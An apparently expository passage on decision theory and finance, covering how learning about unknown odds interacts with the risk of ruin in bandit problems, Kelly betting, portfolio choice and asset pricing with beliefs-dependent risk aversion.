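In an invented two-round version, the gold coin wins with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The agent wants the highest expected final budget and, as before, cannot lose more than its budget. The first toss wins with probability ½, the same as for a fair coin. After a win, the probability that the coin is the one with a 0.8 chance of winning rises to 0.8, so the chance of another win is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a loss, the chance of a win on the next toss falls to 0.32.

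With 1 unit and a coin it knows to be fair, the agent is indifferent between gold and silver as a first move, since both are worth 6. If the weighting is unknown, silver is still worth 6, but gold is worth more. Half the time, gold leaves the agent with 11 units and a coin it now expects to win 68% of the time. It tosses the coin again and expects to finish with 11 + 0.68 × 10 − 0.32 × 10 = 14.6. The other half of the time it is left with nothing, so gold is worth 7.3. With a fair coin, an agent holding 11 units would have played silver and finished with 12. The extra 1.3 comes entirely from being able to act on what a win teaches the agent about the coin.

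| Budget | Gold first | Silver first | Better start | Better start if the coin is known to be fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 6 | Gold | Tie |
| 8 | 10.8 | 10 | Gold | Silver |
| 9 | 11.3 | 11 | Gold | Silver |
| 10 | 11.8 | 12 | Silver | Silver |
| 11 | 14.06 | 13 | Gold | Gold |
| 12 | 14.72 | 14 | Gold | Gold |
| 20 | 22.3 | 22 | Gold | Silver |

Ten is the only whole-number budget at which the agent should start with silver. With 9 or 10 units, losing a toss ruins the agent. The tenth unit adds a full unit to the value of starting with silver but only half a unit to the value of starting with gold, because the agent keeps it only if it wins. This difference is enough to make silver the better start. With 11 units, the agent survives a loss and has 1 unit for the last round. It now considers a win unlikely, but tossing the coin is still worth 0.32 × 11 = 3.52, compared with 2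 for silver, so gold is again the better start.

Two simpler ways of planning go wrong here. An agent that treats the estimate of ½ as settled plays silver at 9 units and gives up 0.3. An agent that allows for learning but ignores ruin chooses as if its budget were always large. At large budgets gold is ahead by 0.3, only because of what the agent can learn from it, so this agent tosses at every budget and gives up 0.2 at 10. The amounts are small, but no rule based only on the belief or only on the budget makes the right choice at both 9 and 10. An agent that knows the coin is fair also gambles at 11, so learning isn't needed to explain that choice.

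### What a trial is worth near ruin

*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) defines the value of experimentation for an action as the value of taking it when the agent will update its belief, minus the value when the belief stays fixed. For an opening gold toss, this value is 1.3 at every budget from 1 to 10. It drops to 0.31 at 11 units and 0.13 at 13, then returns to 1.3 at 18 and stays there.

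The dip occurs because a loss makes the agent doubt gold. If the agent goes broke, it has no later choices for that doubt to affect. An agent that starts with 11 units and loses has one gamble left, which it now values at 3.52 rather than the 5.5 it would have assigned with a fixed belief. An agent that starts with 18 or more still has at least 8 units after a loss, so it can play silver without regret, and its doubts about gold don't lower the value of its position.

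With up to 10 units, the agent can use only good news from its own tosses. Bad news changes its last move only if it starts with 14 to 17 units. A loss then leaves it with 4 to 7 units. With that many, it would toss gold at even odds but prefers silver at odds of 0.32.

A free trial, in which the agent watches one gold toss before the two rounds begin, lets it learn about the odds without risking anything. For an agent with 10 units, a successful trial makes the game worth 17.2 and a failed one leaves it at 12, since the agent can play silver twice. The average is 14.6, which is 2.6 more than the game was worth without the trial. For an agent with 1 unit, the trial adds only 0.16. That agent has so little to lose that starting with gold remains a best choice even after a failed trial. Seeing the failure helps it only if it wins the first round, because it then knows not to toss gold again.

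In this game, information matters least to an agent on the edge of ruin, because a poor agent with capped losses and little time left gambles almost regardless of what it believes.

### The side bet under different beliefs

The side bet from the first section, here a fair one-unit bet settled before the first round, isolates the derived attitude to risk. The thresholds below are values of q*, the lowest acceptable chance of winning.

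| Belief about the gold coin | Value at 9 | Value at 10 | Value at 11 | Value at 12 | Threshold at 10 | Threshold at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly bad (0.2) | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Even prior, after one free failure | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Certainly fair (0.5) | 11 | 12 | 13.75 | 14.5 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Even prior | 11.3 | 12 | 14.06 | 14.72 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
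| Even prior, after one free success | 16.52 | 17.2 | 19.64 | 20.48 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Certainly good (0.8) | 20 | 20.8 | 23.36 | 24.32 | 0.24 | 0.73 |

With the even prior and 10 units, the side bet leads to 9 or 11 units, worth 12.68 on average. Declining is worth 12, so the agent accepts. With 11 units, the bet leads to 10 or 12, worth 13.36 on average. Declining is worth 14.06, so the agent refuses. An agent certain that the gold coin is bad is indifferent in both cases, because it will play silver twice from any of these budgets and so values each extra unit at exactly one unit.

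The two agents have the same linear utility, the same budget and the same odds on the side bet. They disagree only about a different coin, so the side bet's odds cannot explain their different attitudes to risk. The eleventh unit lets an agent survive a lost gold toss, which is valuable only to an agent that plans to make one.

A single observation can change an agent's attitude to risk. If an agent with the even prior sees one free toss lose, its values become 11, 12, 13 and 14, the same as if it knew the coin was bad. Its budget hasn't changed, but it no longer wants the side bet at 10 units and no longer minds it at 11, so it hasn't become more or less cautious in general.

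Learning accounts for only part of the bend. An agent that knows the gold coin is fair also accepts the side bet at 10 units and refuses it at 11, because a capped gamble on a fair coin is already attractive at some budgets. Making the odds uncertain while keeping the same average lowers the threshold at 10 units from 0.36 to 0.25 and raises the threshold at 11 from 0.70 to 0.76. More optimism doesn't keep raising the threshold at 11 units, which is slightly lower for an agent that is certain the coin is good than for one with the even prior.

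### Ruin without a prior

Most of the theory on ruin with unknown odds does without a prior. Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019), in *Open Problem*, introduced the survival bandit, in which the agent tries to earn as much as possible while keeping the probability of ruin low. Its budget rises and falls with its rewards, as in the coin game. They asked how to define regret in this setting, whether results from neighbouring bandit problems carry over, and what strategy solves it. (Regret is the amount by which an agent falls short of one that knew the best action from the start.)

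The invented example shows why regret is a difficulty. With 9 units, tossing gold and tossing again after a win yields 20 on average if the coin is good and 2.6 if it is bad. Playing silver twice yields 11 either way. With an even prior, gold is slightly better, since 20 and 2.6 average 11.3. Without a prior, gold is better if the coin is good and silver is better if it is bad, but there is no basis for giving either case more weight.

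In an ordinary bandit problem, this hardly matters in the long run. An agent can try everything, find the best action and make up for its early mistakes. Perotto, Vakili and colleagues (2021), in *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined*, tested how well standard methods of this kind survive. Every action adds or removes one unit. An agent with budget B that repeats an action with success rate p above ½ avoids ruin forever with probability

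1 − ((1 − p)/p)<sup>B</sup>

and with p of ½ or less it is certain to go broke eventually. The simulated agents started with 10 units and had ten actions, with success rates spaced evenly from 0.45 to 0.55. Repeating the best action for 5,000 rounds kept 86% of the agents alive. Those that had to learn did much worse:

| Method | Survival rate | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy (best record so far, random 10% of the time) | 0.37 | 0.70 |
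| Thompson sampling | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Best average so far | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Bayes-UCB | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| KL-UCB | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Highest total so far | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| UCB1 | 0.25 | 0.91 |

Two of these methods are Bayesian. Thompson sampling draws a success rate for each action from its posterior and picks the action with the highest draw, while Bayes-UCB ranks the actions by an optimistic estimate from its posterior. Both update their beliefs correctly, but neither accounts for the budget, so they explore as if another trial were always possible.

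The survival figures only weakly support Perotto and colleagues' conclusion that the simple methods survive better than the sophisticated ones. With 2,000 repetitions, each rate has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling are effectively tied. The method that follows the highest total survives less often than Thompson sampling. The differences in regret are clearer. The gap between 86% and 37% gives stronger support to the broader recommendation that an agent should coordinate its remaining budget with its confidence in its estimates.

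Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) supplied the theory in *The Survival Bandit Problem*. Their agent judges actions by their past outcomes and is not Bayesian. Its budget works as before. In the main results, each action gives a reward of +1, 0 or −1, and the budget is small compared with the number of rounds.

They proved that no policy is best in every environment, whether the measure is long-run reward or the probability of ruin. For example, an agent might have 1 unit and two actions, one that wins 90% of the time and one that wins 10%, without knowing which is which. Whichever it tries first, in one of the two possible environments it will probably go broke at once, although the other action would probably have kept it going forever. Choosing at random only spreads the risk over both environments. In an ordinary bandit problem, a bad first pull would reduce the total reward only slightly.

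Riou and colleagues therefore looked for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Their lower bound on ruin is easiest to understand as a set of purses. Divide the budget B into shares B₁, …, B<sub>K</sub>, one for each action. The bound is the product, over all the actions, of the probability that repeating the action would eventually empty its purse:

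∏ min(1, (P<sub>k</sub>(−1) / P<sub>k</sub>(+1))<sup>B<sub>k</sub></sup>)

where P<sub>k</sub>(+1) and P<sub>k</sub>(−1) are the chances that action k wins or loses a unit. A policy whose ruin probability is below this figure in one environment must be above it in another. (The bound leaves out actions that can never lose.)

An agent can reach the bound by actually keeping such purses and playing only actions whose purse isn't empty. It goes broke only if every purse is empty, so the order in which it plays the actions doesn't affect its chance of ruin. Riou and colleagues call this family of policies EXPLOIT.

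Suppose the agent has 10 units and two actions that win or lose one unit, with success rates of 60% and 40%. If it knew which was which, its probability of ruin would be (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.7%. If it doesn't know and gives each action 5 units, the units for the worse action will eventually run out, and those for the better action will run out with probability (2/3)<sup>5</sup>. Its probability of ruin is then about 13%, almost eight times as high as if it knew.

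Riou and colleagues allow the split to reflect prior information, so it could depend on the agent's beliefs. In the same example, an agent that believes the first action has an 80% chance of being the good one should put 7 units in that action's purse and 3 in the other. This lowers the average probability of ruin to 10.6%. A Bayesian can pick the best split because a prior lets it average over many environments that are otherwise incomparable.

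The drawback of EXPLOIT policies is that they may abandon a good action after a few unlucky pulls, and that a safe action may not earn much on average. The chance of survival depends on the ratio of wins to losses, while the average reward depends on the difference between them. An action that wins 20% of the time, loses 5% and otherwise does nothing has a ratio of 4 and an average of 0.15. One that wins 60% and loses 40% has a ratio of only 1.5 but an average of 0.2. An agent that starts with 5 units and always repeats the first action is ruined about once in a thousand games, compared with about 13% of the time for the second. An agent should therefore prefer the first action when it is poor and the second when it is rich.

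The policy that Riou and colleagues proved to be Pareto-optimal for long-run reward works this way. It begins with small purses and restarts with larger ones each time its budget passes a new threshold, so it explores more freely as it gets richer. A Bayesian playing the two-round coin game with 1 unit does the reverse and gambles at once. The two results are compatible because no loss in the survival bandit exceeds one unit, so capped liability gives a poor agent almost nothing to exploit, and because the long horizon makes survival valuable, as it did when the odds were known.

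### When ruin or learning is cheap

Learning and survival conflict less if the agent can still use what it has learned after ruin. *Gambler's Ruin Bandit Problem* (Akbarzadeh and Tekin, 2016) is motivated by intensive care. In each round, a patient starts somewhere between a dead end (death) and a goal (discharge), and the patient's position corresponds to the budget. A conservative treatment moves the patient one step toward the goal or the dead end, while a risky one, such as surgery, leads straight to one or the other. The learner doesn't know either treatment's success rate and tries to get as many patients as possible to the goal. It relies on observed frequencies, so it isn't Bayesian.

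If the learner knew the rates, it would use the conservative treatment everywhere except, perhaps, one step from death. Surgery has the same chance of success from any position, so postponing it while the patient has steps to spare doesn't reduce the patient's chances. Suppose the conservative treatment moves the patient up or down with equal probability and the goal is ten steps from death. One step from death, surgery is then the better choice if it succeeds more than 10% of the time. Above that rate, an agent with no preference for risk would again gamble near ruin.

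A dead end is serious for the patient but does the learner little harm, because it ends only one round and the learner can use what it saw to treat the next patient. Akbarzadeh and Tekin found that the learner's total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and for some success rates never exceeds a fixed amount. That limit probably exists because, where surgery is the right last resort, treating patients well keeps providing evidence on both treatments. Elsewhere the learner has to operate now and then just to check how well surgery works.

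An agent can also lose little while learning if it can make small bets. In the game of red-and-black, a gambler tries to reach a target and may stake any part of its fortune on each bet. *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability* (Berry, Heath and Sudderth, 1974) gives strategies that come close to the best result for every possible chance of winning. A gambler who doesn't know the odds, and has no prior over them, can therefore do nearly as well as one who knows them. The seemingly contrary result of Riou and colleagues comes from a game with a larger minimum loss. A red-and-black gambler can stake a tiny part of its fortune, so it can presumably learn the odds while losing almost nothing. In the survival bandit each loss takes a whole unit, which may be the agent's last, and in the coin game a loss takes ten.

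A player can also limit the danger by quitting. *Deciding when to Quit the Gambler's Ruin Game with Unknown Probabilities* studies a player who doesn't know the chance of winning each round but can stop at any time and keep the earnings. The player has to estimate that chance from past rounds and weigh it against a budget that changes by one unit at a time.

### Trials that an agent should not run

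An agent that can abstain from a dangerous trial learns nothing when it does. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, gave an agent a task policy that works well on familiar inputs and unpredictably on unfamiliar ones. On each input the agent either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to the policy, which earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The agent has neither a prior nor a budget. For protection, it relies on the assumption that similar inputs have similar rewards, with the reward changing by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

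The paper's first theorem shows that an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret after that single trial, if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Many bandit methods commit in the first round because they begin by trying every action once.

The second theorem is about the limits of caution. Suppose there are 100 rounds, every input lies at distance 100 from the familiar case, and L is 1. Committing might earn 1 each time, or it might lose 99. If the two are equally likely, an agent that ever commits has an expected regret of at least 49.5, and one that never commits has an expected regret of 50. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so no amount of cleverness brings the average regret per round to zero. (The proof uses an even prior over two worlds as a device, although the agent itself has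 none.)

When some inputs are familiar, the agent can do better. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar case, and only where the evidence hasn't shown that committing is harmful. For any fixed distribution of inputs, its average regret per round goes to zero, though the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows.

The trusted region grows with the horizon, so an agent with a longer future takes more dangerous trials. In the coin game with known odds, a longer future made a poor agent safer. Liaw and Plaut's agent bears the full loss from a disaster but goes on playing, so a longer future gives it more time to profit from what it learned. The coin player loses only what it has, but it also loses the rest of its future. Capped losses also mean that an agent risks less by experimenting than the full harm its experiments could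 cause.

### A budget of trials

"Budget" has a different meaning in much of the literature on learning. Guha (2026), in *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization*, studied an agent whose budget is a fixed number of trials, after which it must choose one option permanently. The agent is fully Bayesian, with a known prior for each option, and the rewards it sees during the trials matter only as evidence. Each trial uses one unit of the budget whatever its outcome, so the agent can run out of opportunities to learn, but bad luck can't ruin it.

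Even without the risk of ruin, planning is hard because the best plan depends on the joint state of knowledge about all the options, and the number of such states grows exponentially. The Gittins index, a standard way to rank actions one at a time when rewards count as they come in, is no longer optimal. Guha gave an efficient algorithm that always achieves at least 43% of the value of the best plan, compared with one third for an earlier method. Guha also gave an algorithm that approaches 63% under further conditions. An agent that had to avoid ruin would also need to track its money.

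An agent can also have a derived risk attitude toward its budget of trials. Suppose there are ten options, each good with probability 0.1, and one trial reveals whether an option is good. The agent picks a good option with probability 0.1 with no trials, 0.19 with one and 0.271 with two. Each further trial adds less, so an agent with one trial would refuse a fair coin toss that would leave it with either two trials or none. Now suppose the agent chooses between a sure 0.5 and an option equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and learns the option's value only on the second trial. One trial is then worth no more than none, while two raise the expected result from 0.5 to 0.75, so an agent with one trial would stake it for any chance of getting a second.

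## Investors who learn about returns

Unlike the coin player in the last two sections, an investor can usually choose how much to risk. She can put 1% of her wealth into a stock or 60%, so a bad year need not ruin her, and she can watch the price whether or not she owns the stock. Most of the reasons why learning would change an agent's attitude to risk therefore don't apply to her, but what she has learned still changes how much she invests, sometimes a great deal.

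### The Kelly bettor

A Kelly bettor, named after John Kelly, who published the rule in 1956, maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. Suppose she can stake any fraction f of her wealth on a coin at even money, and m is her predictive probability of winning. She picks f to maximise

m × log(1 + f) + (1 − m) × log(1 − f)

and the best choice is f = 2m − 1. A negative answer means that she should bet on the other side.

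The coin with unknown weighting from the previous section wins with probability 0.8 or 0.2, which are equally likely at first. With m = 0.5 the bettor stakes nothing, but she watches the toss. After one win m is 0.68 and she stakes 36% of her wealth. After two wins m is about 0.765 and she stakes about 53%. If she became certain that the coin's probability of winning was 0.8, she would stake 60%.

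Someone who saw only the stakes might think that she was getting bolder. But this is purely an odds effect. The logarithm turns products into sums, so the growth she expects from later bets is simply added to the logarithm of what she has now:

V<sub>n</sub>(b, π) = log b + h<sub>n</sub>(π)

Good news raises h but doesn't change the curvature in b. She will therefore accept a bet of a tenth of her wealth on an unrelated coin only if her chance of winning is at least 52.5%, both before the first toss and after twenty wins in a row.

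*Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion* (Browne and Whitt, 1996) derives optimal gambling and investment policies for this kind of problem, in which the parameters of the random process are unobserved random variables. In the coin example, the bettor uses m exactly as she would use a known probability. She doesn't need to experiment, because she learns the same thing from each toss whatever she stakes.

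Her ignorance also costs her surprisingly little. A win multiplies her wealth by 2m and a loss by 2(1 − m), so her wealth after n tosses is her starting wealth times 2<sup>n</sup> times the probability that her prior gave to the sequence that came up. Half of that prior was on the true coin, so she has at least half as much as a bettor who knew the weighting from the start, however long they play. After three wins, for example, she has 2.08 times her starting wealth and the informed bettor has 4.10 times. Not knowing the odds did far more harm in the survival bandit.

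A bettor who stakes only part of her wealth on each bet never goes completely broke, although she can come close. Cook and Flaherty (2024), in *Hedging in Sequential Experiments*, give the example of a coin that wins 75% of the time, for which the Kelly stake is half the bettor's wealth. Three losses in a row leave her with an eighth of what she had. They point out that a researcher with a limited budget might regard this as ruin, and it would strictly be ruin if the smallest permitted bet exceeded what remained.

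### Constant relative risk aversion

The logarithm belongs to a family of utility functions that economists use more than any other:

u(b) = b<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ)

The number γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which equals the budget times the Arrow–Pratt coefficient. It's the same for every budget, which is why this is called constant relative risk aversion. The square root from the first section is, up to a factor of 2, the case γ = ½, and the logarithm is the limiting case γ = 1. Investors with a higher γ are more cautious.

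Suppose this investor faces several rounds in which she can stake any fraction of her wealth, and the returns depend on something she is learning about. Her value function then splits into two factors:

V<sub>n</sub>(b, π) = [b<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ)] × F<sub>n</sub>(π)

The proof works backwards from the last round. With no rounds left, F is 1. A stake of f with a return of R turns b into b(1 + fR). If the formula holds with n − 1 rounds left, we can take b<sup>1−γ</sup> outside the expectation because utility is a power function. This leaves the average of (1 + fR)<sup>1−γ</sup> × F<sub>n−1</sub>(π′), which doesn't involve b. So the best f doesn't depend on her wealth, and F<sub>n</sub>(π) is the value of this average at that f.

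As the first section showed, beliefs drop out of the derived risk attitude under this form. An investor with γ = 2 will bet a tenth of her wealth on an unrelated coin only if her chance of winning is at least 55%, whether she thinks stocks are about to soar or crash. An agent can therefore learn and have a future to plan for without its attitude to risk changing with its beliefs.

The counterexample assumes that every opportunity scales with wealth, but this often fails for real investors. It fails when there are minimum stakes, as with the 2-unit project, when borrowing limits don't scale with wealth, and when the investor earns a salary. Suppose an investor has savings of 100 and is sure of future earnings worth another 100, against which she can borrow freely. If γ = 2 over the total, her relative risk aversion over her savings alone is 2 × 100/200 = 1. If she then learns that her earnings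 will be worth 300, it falls to 2 × 100/400 = 0.5. She will now risk more of her savings on an unrelated coin toss, although neither her savings nor the odds of any bet have changed. The news about her job has caused a real change in her attitude to risking her savings.

### Hedging against what she may learn

The factorisation applies only to bets unrelated to what the investor is learning about. A bet on the stock market itself is different, because the return changes both her wealth and her opinion of the market.

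In this version of the coin example, the bettor has won once, m = 0.68, and one more round will follow the next toss. If she wins that toss, she will have more money and a better opinion of the coin. If she loses, she will have less money and will again think the odds are even, so she will sit out the last round. The figures below come from solving this two-round problem. For comparison, the middle column shows how much she would stake on an unrelated coin that she knows wins 68% of the time.

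| Relative risk aversion γ | Stake on an unrelated coin | Stake on the coin she is learning about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| 1 (Kelly) | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 7.9% |

The two coins offer the same chance of the same payoff. Economists call the difference between the columns hedging demand. It depends on whether an extra dollar is worth more to her when her prospects are good or when they are poor. Good prospects make a dollar more valuable because it can grow more, but they also make it less valuable because she will be richer by the end. When γ is above 1, the second effect is larger, so she prefers to have more money when the news is bad and reduces a bet that pays off when the news is good. When γ is below 1, she increases that bet, and for the Kelly bettor the two effects cancel exactly.

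*The Role of Learning in Dynamic Portfolio Decisions* (Brennan, 1998) is about a long-horizon investor who is unsure of the average return on a risky asset. The prospect of learning more about that average makes her hold more or less of the asset, depending on whether she is more or less tolerant of risk than an investor with logarithmic utility.

The effect is small over two tosses but can be large over a working life. The standard continuous-time problem has an exact solution. Suppose the investor trades continuously, cares only about her wealth T years from now, and knows how volatile stocks are but not their average return. Let μ be her current estimate of the average return in excess of a safe asset, σ the yearly volatility, and N the number of years of data behind the estimate. The share of her wealth that she should hold in stocks is

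μ / (σ² × [γ + (γ − 1) × T/N])

An investor who had no more to learn would hold μ/(γσ²). Learning therefore has the same effect on her holdings as replacing γ with the larger or smaller number in the square brackets. To take round figures, let μ be 6%, σ 20% and γ 4, with 25 years of data. The investor would hold 37.5% in stocks if she treated her estimate as settled. With a horizon of 20 years the number in brackets is 6.4, and she should hold only 23.4%. An investor with γ = ½ goes the other way. Over ten years she should borrow to hold stocks worth five times her wealth, up from three times. (With T as long as N, the formula gives her no finite answer at all, which is one reason to doubt that many people have a γ that low.)

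Now suppose ten years pass and the returns leave the cautious investor's estimate at 6%. With 35 years of data and ten years to go, she should hold 30.9%. If her estimate is still 6% at the end of her horizon, the share is back up to 37.5%. The share rises because she has less left to learn. This isn't an odds effect, since her estimate of the return stays the same, and her γ hasn't changed, so she treats unrelated bets exactly as before. An analyst who worked out her risk aversion from her holdings as if she had nothing more to learn would get 6.4 at the start and 4 at the end, and would wrongly conclude that she had become less risk-averse with age.

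### Putting beliefs into the utility function

Models in which learning does not change risk aversion have trouble explaining stock prices. In the usual model of an economy, one representative consumer with power utility owns everything, and assets that pay off when consumption is high must offer a premium because she needs the money less then. For a claim on next year's consumption, the premium is about γσ², where σ is now the volatility of consumption growth. If σ is 2% a year and γ is 2, the premium is 0.08%, whereas the historical premium on stocks has been several percent.

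Uncertainty about the average growth rate barely raises the risk premium. Collin-Dufresne, Johannes and Lochstoer describe the conventional wisdom that learning about such parameters has a negligible effect on prices, and illustrate it with normally distributed growth whose mean is unknown. Uncertainty about the mean multiplies the variance of next year's growth by 1 + A, where A shrinks as data accumulate. With a hundred years of data, A is about 0.01, so the premium rises from 0.08% to 0.081%.

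One response is beliefs-dependent utility, which the first section introduced. Including beliefs in the utility function affects asset prices only if they change the value of an extra unit of consumption. Suppose π is the probability of a boom, c is consumption, and utility is log c − k × π(1 − π) for some positive k. This consumer dislikes not knowing which state the economy is in, and would pay for news that she couldn't use. But the beliefs are in a separate term, so an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c to her whatever she believes. Adding that term therefore doesn't change her attitude to bets on this year's consumption, or the prices of assets in an economy where she is the representative consumer.

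Pietro Veronesi introduced the idea in *Belief Dependent Utilities, Aversion to State-Uncertainty and Asset Prices* (2001). He reinterpreted standard axioms of choice to allow utility functions that depend on beliefs, and defined an aversion to "state-uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about the hidden state of the economy. In one version, consistent with habit formation (where people judge consumption against what they are used to), this becomes an aversion to uncertainty about the long-run average of future consumption. Calibrated to real consumption data, Veronesi's model closely matches the average behaviour of asset returns. It helps to explain the high premium on stocks, the low interest rate and the high volatility of stock prices. It also produces a path for volatility that is in line with what happened, based on the consumer's estimated uncertainty about growth, which rises and falls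 as data arrive.

Berrada, Detemple and Rindisbacher (2018), in *Asset pricing with beliefs-dependent risk aversion and learning*, let risk aversion vary. Growth in their model economy switches between regimes that nobody can observe directly, and investors infer the probability of each regime from the data. Risk aversion is a nonlinear function of consumption and these probabilities.

A simplified version shows how such a function can arise. Suppose people have a relative risk aversion of γ<sub>i</sub> in regime i, but can only assign it a probability π<sub>i</sub>. Averaging the power utilities over the regimes gives an overall relative risk aversion of

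R(c, π) = Σ π<sub>i</sub> γ<sub>i</sub> c<sup>−γ<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ π<sub>i</sub> c<sup>−γ<sub>i</sub></sup>

This is a weighted average of the γ<sub>i</sub>, with weights that depend on both beliefs and consumption. Suppose γ is 1.4 in a boom and 2 in a recession, and consumption is 0.5 on some scale. An extra unit of consumption is then worth 2.64 in a boom and 4 in a recession. If the probability of a recession rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the expected worth of that unit rises by 28%, although consumption hasn't changed. With a constant risk aversion of 1.7, consumption would have to fall by 13.5% to have the same effect, and a whole country's consumption hardly ever falls that much. Stocks do badly when people come to expect a recession, so investors demand a premium for holding them, and the premium can be large even if consumption is smooth and risk aversion is low.

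Berrada and colleagues solved their model in closed form and found such additional terms in the reward for bearing risk, the interest rate and the volatility of stocks. They then estimated a version with three regimes by the generalised method of moments, which picks the parameters that make the model's averages, variances and correlations match those in the data as closely as possible. The estimated model matches the premium on stocks, their volatility, and their correlations with consumption and dividends. It also reproduces the rise in the premium and in volatility in bad times. The estimated risk aversion varies only between 1.44 and 1.93.

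That range is narrow. To bet a tenth of her consumption on an unrelated coin toss, an investor at the bottom of the range would need about a 53.6% chance of winning, and one at the top about 54.8%. Hardly anyone would notice that difference in a person's behaviour. If the simplified version is a fair guide, the changes in attitude matter little in themselves, and most of the effect on prices comes from how beliefs change what a dollar is worth to the investor.

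*Asset Pricing with Endogenous Beliefs-Dependent Risk Aversion* (Ouysse, 2023) uses power utility with a risk aversion coefficient that varies over time, and its consumer forms expectations about how averse to uncertainty the economy as a whole will be. Investors earn a reward for "preferences risk" on top of the usual reward for consumption risk, because they want compensation for holding a stock that falls just as everyone becomes more averse to risk. The estimated aversion rises in bad times and is only mildly volatile, with its swings concentrated in recessions. Ouysse also found that these swings are larger, and more concentrated around recessions, when the consumer has less information.

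### Whether the extra function explains anything

A sceptic can object that a utility function that includes beliefs has a free part, which can be chosen to fit almost anything. For a single asset, this is true. Suppose an economy is either calm or worried each year, with equal probability. Consumption is constant and a stock pays a dividend of 1 every year, but it sells for 10 in calm years and 8 in worried ones. Ordinary utility can't explain those prices, because nothing that matters to the consumer differs between the two kinds of year. But suppose an extra unit of consumption is worth 25% more to her in worried years, and she discounts the future by about 10% a year. The model then produces exactly those prices. It could match any other pair of positive prices with a different percentage and discount rate. The same holds for any finite number of states, by a standard theorem about matrices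 with positive entries (the Perron–Frobenius theorem).

The trick stops working when the same function has to price a second asset. In the example, a safe one-year bond would have to yield −1.1% in calm years and 23.6% in worried years. Real interest rates don't behave like that, so anyone who looked at the bond market would reject the story. The number of facts that one function has to fit at the same time is therefore more important than how well it fits any one of them. Korniotis and Delikouras, in *Asset Pricing with and without Garbage*, apply a stricter standard of this sort. They argue that every test of a consumption-based model is really a joint test of three things, namely the consumption data, the assumed preferences and the assumed behaviour of consumption over time. They estimate the last two together and add the variance of the interest rate to the facts that a model must match.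 (The garbage in the title is one of the substitutes that economists have tried for official consumption figures. It does not rescue the standard model with power utility.)

The published models have some empirical support, though not all of it is equally strong. *Asset Pricing with Regime-Dependent Preferences and Learning* (Berrada, Detemple and Rindisbacher, 2013) presents an earlier model with a single source of risk, which matches the long-run interest rate, the premium and volatility of stocks, and the behaviour of consumption growth. It also builds an index of recessions from the model and evaluates the index's performance. Their 2018 paper reports that the model's volatility follows realised volatility well over time, and that a quantity they call the information risk premium strongly predicts future stock returns. These last two results seem more persuasive than the matched averages,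 since the estimation procedure is designed to match averages. Ouysse tested her model on cross-sections of stocks, where a single function has to price many assets at once, and found that the average errors were economically small.

The function also gives the modeller less freedom than it seems to. It stays the same from year to year, and only the beliefs that go into it change. If those beliefs come from applying Bayes' rule to growth data, the modeller cannot choose a new value each time prices move oddly. The modeller can still choose the number of regimes, the risk aversion in each and the scale on which consumption is measured. The choice of scale is easy to overlook. In the simplified version above, fear of a recession raises the worth of an extra unit when consumption is 0.5, has no effect when it is 1, and lowers the worth when it is 2. At 2, stocks that fall on bad news would therefore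 carry a smaller premium rather than a larger one.

Gordon and St-Amour (2004), in *Asset Returns and State-Dependent Risk Preferences*, went further and estimated a model without specifying how risk aversion depends on the state of the economy. Their estimates differ sharply from those of models with fixed risk aversion, because consumption risk no longer has to account for the whole premium. The estimates indicate how risk aversion would have to vary to fit the data, if it does vary, but they can't show that it does, because changing preferences are the only other thing in the model that could explain the rest of the premium.

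The best way to constrain these models is to measure beliefs, or something close to them, independently of prices. In *Technology Shocks and Asset Pricing*, Merella and Satchell (2014) add a published confidence index to a power utility function. The otherwise standard model then matches the excess return on stocks and the volatility of consumption growth at a reasonable level of risk aversion, and the result holds for several confidence indicators and data frequencies. Modellers cannot adjust the survey results to fit the stock market, but if people feel confident because their shares have gone up, the index would bring price data back into the model.

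Bekaert, Engstrom and Xu (2021), in *The Time Variation in Risk Appetite and Uncertainty*, constructed separate measures of risk aversion and economic uncertainty. Their measure of risk aversion is substantially correlated with consumer confidence, and in early 2020 it reacted more strongly to new COVID cases than their proxy for uncertainty did. This is roughly what one would expect if bad news made people less willing to bear risk as well as less sure of the odds. But the measure depends on a model of asset prices, and nobody tested investors' risk aversion directly in March 2020 by offering them a bet unrelated to the news, such as one on a coin toss.

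Risk aversion can also depend on beliefs for a reason other than taste. In *Generalized Robustness and Dynamic Pessimism*, Maenhout, Vedolin and Xing study an investor who worries that her model of the economy is wrong and guards against this by favouring pessimistic alternatives. Her degree of pessimism changes over time, and her distorted beliefs drive her risk aversion. Someone who saw only her trades might be unable to distinguish her from an investor whose utility depended on beliefs from the start.

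The most direct rival explanation keeps ordinary preferences and changes what investors learn about. Adam, Marcet and Nicolini (2016), in *Stock Market Volatility and Learning*, assume that investors don't fully understand how the market sets prices and learn about price growth from past prices. When prices rise, they expect further rises and bid prices up again, until their optimism fades and prices fall. The model accounts for the volatility of returns, the large and persistent swings in the ratio of prices to dividends, and the predictability of returns over long horizons. It passes a formal test of overall fit, provided the test leaves out the premium on stocks.

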